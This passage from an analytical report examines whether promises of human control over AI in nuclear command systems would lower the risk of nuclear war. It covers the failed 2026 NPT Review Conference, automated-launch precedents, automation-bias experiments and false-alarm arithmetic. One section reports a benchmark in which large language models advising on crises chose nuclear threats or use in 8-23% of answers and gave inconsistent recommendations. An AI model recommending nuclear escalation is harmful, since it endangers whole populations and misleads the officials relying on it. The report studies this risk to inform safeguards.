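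The P3 had voted against Mexico's resolution, so their support for a collective text was not assured. But that resolution made demands about the whole of NC3 and asked for published policies. The conference drafts were much shorter and less demanding, so a government could oppose the resolution and still accept them.

Russia most likely objected to the wording, and the other four accepted its removal. One determined objection is enough in a body that works by consensus, and Viet removed other passages that Russia disliked. Between Rev. 3 and Rev. 4, he cut a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme and another on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy. Flatoff and Kimball apparently attribute both deletions to Russian objections. None of these accounts describes the P3 or China defending human control in the last week. However, another government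 may have supported Russia privately, so the public record can't prove that Russia acted alone.

Russia said the reference was unnecessary, but this reason is hard to assess without the full statement. Russia may have meant that national pledges already cover the point, since its own report to the conference had just promised a decisive human role. In earlier UN debates, it had also objected that states have no shared definition of human control.

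If Russia keeps its own promise, the sentence in Rev. 2 would have required little or no change in how it runs its forces. But a government can interpret a pledge in its national report as it likes, and withdraw it in the next one. A sentence agreed by the whole membership would have given other parties grounds to ask, at every later meeting, how Russia was carrying it out. Russia's wish to avoid such questions probably explains the objection better than any plan to automate a launch, although the objection makes the national pledge look less firm.

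### The collapse over Iran

The dispute that ended the conference was about Iran, not AI. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and again in 2026, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. On the first day, the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

The language on Iran changed across the drafts. The zero draft named Iran as a safeguards concern but also noted "grave concerns" at the attacks on its facilities. The United States opposed the reference to the attacks, and Viet left it out of Rev. 1. Rev. 1 and Rev. 2 supported a diplomatic solution. Rev. 3 dropped that support and stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". That sentence remained, in brackets, as paragraph 15 of Rev. 4.

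Diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball said that the US delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected to the removal of criticism of the attacks. On 22 May Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put Rev. 4 forward for a decision. He told reporters that he wanted to stay neutral and that no state had blocked the draft, because he had never sought a decision on it. He said that more than one section had caused difficulties, but that the Iran paragraph was "a very important reason" for the impasse.

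The United States and Iran blamed each other. The US representative said his delegation had been ready to join Rev. 4 and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". Iran's delegate accused two nuclear-armed states of attacking his country and then misusing the conference to distort reality.

Even with a compromise on Iran, the conference might not have adopted the document. Japan and South Korea were unhappy that it no longer mentioned North Korea, several European governments wanted the paragraph on Zaporizhzhia back, and many non-nuclear-weapon States thought the disarmament section lacked substance. If they had all accepted it anyway, the conference would have adopted a text in which the nuclear-weapon States promised nothing about human control. The United States was prepared to join that text, although it had just affirmed the principle of human control in its own report.

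Adoption could still have helped indirectly, through the provisions on national reports. Rev. 3 would have given each nuclear-weapon State a public session at future review conferences, where other parties could discuss its report. The UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. Elbahtimy considered this arrangement the most concrete element of the draft. A delegate could have asked the United States what "in all cases" covers, or Russia what makes human involvement "decisive". By Rev. 4, the discussions of national reports had moved from open plenary to private sessions, according to InDepthNews.

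On the last afternoon, the United States tried to save paragraphs 37 to 43, on improving the review process, by making them a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, Russia rejected it, and China objected to singling out one part of a package. According to the United Nations, Viet found no consensus on this either, so the parties left without a new procedure for questioning existing promises.

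### After the conference

On the closing day, Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that he described it as "not surprising" when he spoke to the Arms Control Association in June. The New Agenda Coalition said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States, given how flexible many other parties had been. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for UNIDIR, found that divisions remained over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

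The Arms Control Association made a more specific suggestion. It wants the five nuclear-weapon States to begin negotiating a binding declaration on "maintaining effective human control over nuclear use" and to work out best practices for limiting the risks of AI in nuclear and other military systems. A binding declaration would be a stronger commitment than anything in the conference drafts. The format also suits Russia's stated preference for talks among nuclear-armed states, because the five would write the text themselves.

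The difficulty is getting the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate together. On 21 May, the day language on human control was removed from the draft, the P3 issued a joint statement urging all five to hold multilateral talks on strategic stability and adopt concrete risk reduction measures. China had already rejected the American version of this proposal. Its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference on 29 April that the plan was an attempt to shift the special responsibilities of the country with the largest arsenal onto others, and that China had "no interest" in it. Russia and China regretted that the United States had passed up chances to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, which expired in February 2026. Human control is a much narrower subject than any of these, and the five could in principle settle it separately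 through their existing P5 meetings.

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear ban treaty) issued a call on 4 December 2026, at a conference that the nuclear-armed states boycotted. The call does not commit any state that operates NC3, because none of them belongs to that treaty. The NPT parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and their next Review Conference in 2031.

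## Would a promise of human control lower the risk of nuclear war?

A promise of human control would probably lower the risk of nuclear war, but only a little. It would help rule out a computer that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which no state is known to operate today. It would do less to prevent a more likely danger, which is that a leader with minutes to decide orders a launch because a computer has wrongly reported an attack. How much it reduced that danger would depend on whether it covered warning and advice as well as the launch decision, and on what governments did to carry it out.

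### Ruling out automated launch

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent for automated launch, a semi-automatic Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A person still had to order the launch, so a promise worded like the Biden–Xi statement would not clearly have forbidden the system.

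The analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated launch system. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond, and an enemy that is sure of retaliation has less reason to strike first. On this view, a ban on automated launch would weaken deterrence.

The argument is weak for the largest nuclear powers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, because even an attacker with AI would have to destroy submarines, silo fields and air bases. A state whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for a person to decide whether to launch. The argument is stronger for India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose smaller forces are easier to destroy.

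### Automated threats as a bargaining tool

A leader might also automate launch to win a confrontation. Threats against a nuclear-armed rival are hard to believe, since carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer programmed to fire would do so regardless, so handing it the decision could make the threat more believable and pressure the rival to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat, in which either Putin kept control of the decision to launch or an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

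In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version of the threat, with about half reading each. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. For the second experiment, which had about 1,060 participants, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy the threat.

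In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both forms of the threat. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for each, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated.

These results suggest that some governments could be tempted to automate, which a promise of human control might prevent. But the temptation looks modest, because the politicians, who are closest to real decision-makers, did not find the automated threat more believable. The scenario also stated that British and US intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which a real government would struggle to prove to its rivals. The experiments measured what the targets of a threat believe, so they can't show how likely a real system is to launch by mistake.

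### Reassurance, cost and agreed words

If rivals believe each other's promises of human control, neither has to plan for a machine that fires on a faulty signal. But the promise does not address nuclear planners' other fears. SIPRI notes that AI could make conventional weapons better at finding and destroying missiles, submarines and command posts. A state that expects to lose its nuclear forces may feel pressure to use them first, even if people remain in charge throughout. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

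States would give up little by promising human control of only the final decision. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in this decision was "currently impractical". The word "currently" leaves open that this could change, which is a reason to seek a promise before the technology improves.

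Nuclear-armed states would have to give up more if the promise also covered warning and advice. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

Supporters also hope that agreed wording would give later negotiators something to build on, but the record is mixed. The first draft of a US-led political declaration on military AI in 2023 contained the P3 sentence on human control, but the United States removed it when seeking other governments' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear-armed states feared that stressing human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Drafters could address this fear by adding that the promise does not justify any nuclear use, much as Zimbabwe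 said when it voted for Mexico's resolution.

### An illustrative false alarm

An invented example shows why a person in the loop may not be enough. Suppose that an attack is under way on 1 day in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days there would be 10 attacks, of which the system would detect 9.9 on average, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

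9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9%

Suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold and changes nothing else. The chance that an alarm is real becomes 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10), or about 50%. This is a large improvement, but a leader who launched on every alarm would still be wrong about half the time.

Operators may also trust the better system more. The last two rows of the table show how many false alarms would reach the leader if officers rejected 95% of them and if they rejected only half.

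| Over a million days | Original system | With a tenth of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 50% |
| False alarms passed on if officers reject 95% | 5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms passed on if officers reject 50% | 50 | 5 |

A new system that cut false alarms from 100 to 10 would bring no benefit if officers rejected 95% of the old system's false alarms but only half of the new one's, because five would reach the leader in both cases.

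An officer who rejected nearly every alarm would also reject real attacks. To distinguish real attacks from false alarms, the officer needs independent evidence. Suppose a separate radar confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. If the radar shows nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 9% to about 0.1%. If it confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 91%. A second screen showing the same satellite data would add no new evidence, however carefully the officer studied it.

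A human in the loop cannot correct the system when it misses an attack, because no alarm sounds. False alarms are also harder to reject in a crisis. If the chance of an attack on any given day rose to 1 in 1,000, about 91% of the original system's alarms would be real. An officer would then have good reason to believe any alarm, including a false one.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. His case is the usual argument for keeping people involved, but there would have been just as much human involvement if he had believed the computer and passed the warning on.

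### How often people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. A person may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This supports the example's assumption that a better warning system could make officers less critical of it.

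Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main test covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

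Across all these trials, including those where the AI was right, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the public had an 18.2% chance of following it and the cadets an 8.3% chance. Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

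The result is encouraging because it suggests that military training may reduce automation bias, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of training. The cadets also knew more about AI, did better in the practice rounds and took part three years later. They were students identifying aircraft, with no lives at stake, whereas an officer assessing a missile warning may have no picture to check. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a threat that the system has missed. Even an error rate of 8% would be alarming if a single error could start a nuclear war.

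Human control does not always make decisions safer, because people can also err by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct computer identification.

### When software shapes the decision

AI can influence a leader well before anyone considers a launch. SIPRI's 2025 study distinguishes software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends a response. Even a description can push a leader towards escalation through what it emphasises. SIPRI argues that AI may predict physical events, such as where a missile will land, well but is less reliable at inferring an enemy's intentions. The study analyses possible pathways to escalation without new data, so it can't establish how likely any of them is.

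People remained in control of Soviet nuclear weapons throughout the 1983 war scare, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the scare was partly due to biased results from VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union used to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They write that officials fed the program selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears.

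More recently, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. They gave every version to each of eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

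The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% of answers (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM), and both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of cases. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

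The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader could not tell from one confident recommendation that asking again might have produced a different one.

The benchmark is weak evidence of how AI would perform inside real NC3. The models had to choose from a fixed list of options, had no classified data and could not ask for more information. Developers have since released newer models. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent. The findings are a good reason to test any such system repeatedly before it advises officials, but they do not show that any nuclear command uses one in this way.

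The P3 promise, which extends to "informing" a decision, could limit such tools, but the Biden–Xi statement could not.

### Can anyone define or check it?

The undefined terms that Russia complained about are a real weakness. Su and colleagues note that one government may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, while another may take it to mean a human on the loop. Both might therefore sign the same promise while disagreeing about the systems it was meant to limit.

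Specialists at Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) distinguished nominal from meaningful human control. They said control is meaningful only if decision-makers understand the system, can challenge its output, have access to independent assessments, and have the authority and time to reject its advice. An official who merely approves a recommendation at the end might meet none of these conditions. The participants also warned that people might have to spend any time AI saved on checking its results.

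A promise of human control would be harder to verify than a missile ban. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. That treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the outwardly identical SS-25, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will behave safely. Software can also change after an inspection, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command computers.

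A narrow promise may still be worth having. An automated launch system works as a threat only if other states know about it, so a government that wanted to use one for bargaining would have to announce it and break the promise openly. The need to announce it does not help against a state that secretly builds such a system to guarantee retaliation, or that quietly automates its warning systems. But the Pugwash participants were right that verification problems should not prevent early agreement that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

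The promise mostly restates what governments already intend. It would be useful because it would make those intentions harder to abandon, particularly in a crisis, when automation might look useful. A collective promise would make a reversal more damaging diplomatically, though probably not enough to restrain a leader who believed that national survival was at stake. Kimball considers national policies and executive orders too easy to change, and wants new legislation and international agreements as well.

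### Putting the promise into practice

Governments could begin by defining human control for nuclear systems separately from the long-running talks on autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues suggest a UN study in which states would say which risks matter most to them. The Pugwash conditions would be a useful starting point because officials could turn them into practical questions, such as how many minutes an officer has and whether a second source of warning is independent.

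Specific limits for each stage of NC3 would lower the risk more than a general promise of human control. Kimball proposes keeping AI used in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and barring AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or new nuclear targets during a war. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, possibly including vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Such a ban could affect Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A person might order its launch but have little control over it afterward.

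SIPRI suggests requiring authorisation from several people at critical points. This would be a real change in France, Russia and the United States, where the leader alone can order a nuclear strike. Getting several authorisations would also take time, and the United States and Russia have little of it because they keep forces ready to launch on warning of an attack. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would probably help more with the false alarm in the example than any rule on AI, since leaders could wait to see whether warheads arrived.

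States could exchange information on testing without revealing their software. They could compare how they measure false alarms, how they train operators to question a computer, and how they check that repeated runs give the same answer. Su and colleagues suggest common frameworks for assessing AI risks among states that already cooperate on strategic matters, and want national fail-safe reviews to cover failures of AI models. SIPRI has already brought diplomats and specialists from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states to a workshop in Stockholm, where they discussed three scenarios of AI and nuclear escalation. Officials who run warning systems would need to hold similar discussions with each other.

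Kimball proposes that governments report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and the measures they have taken to reduce the risks. A useful report would state at which stages a country uses AI, what independent evidence supports each system's output and who can overrule it. Governments could omit details that would help an attacker.
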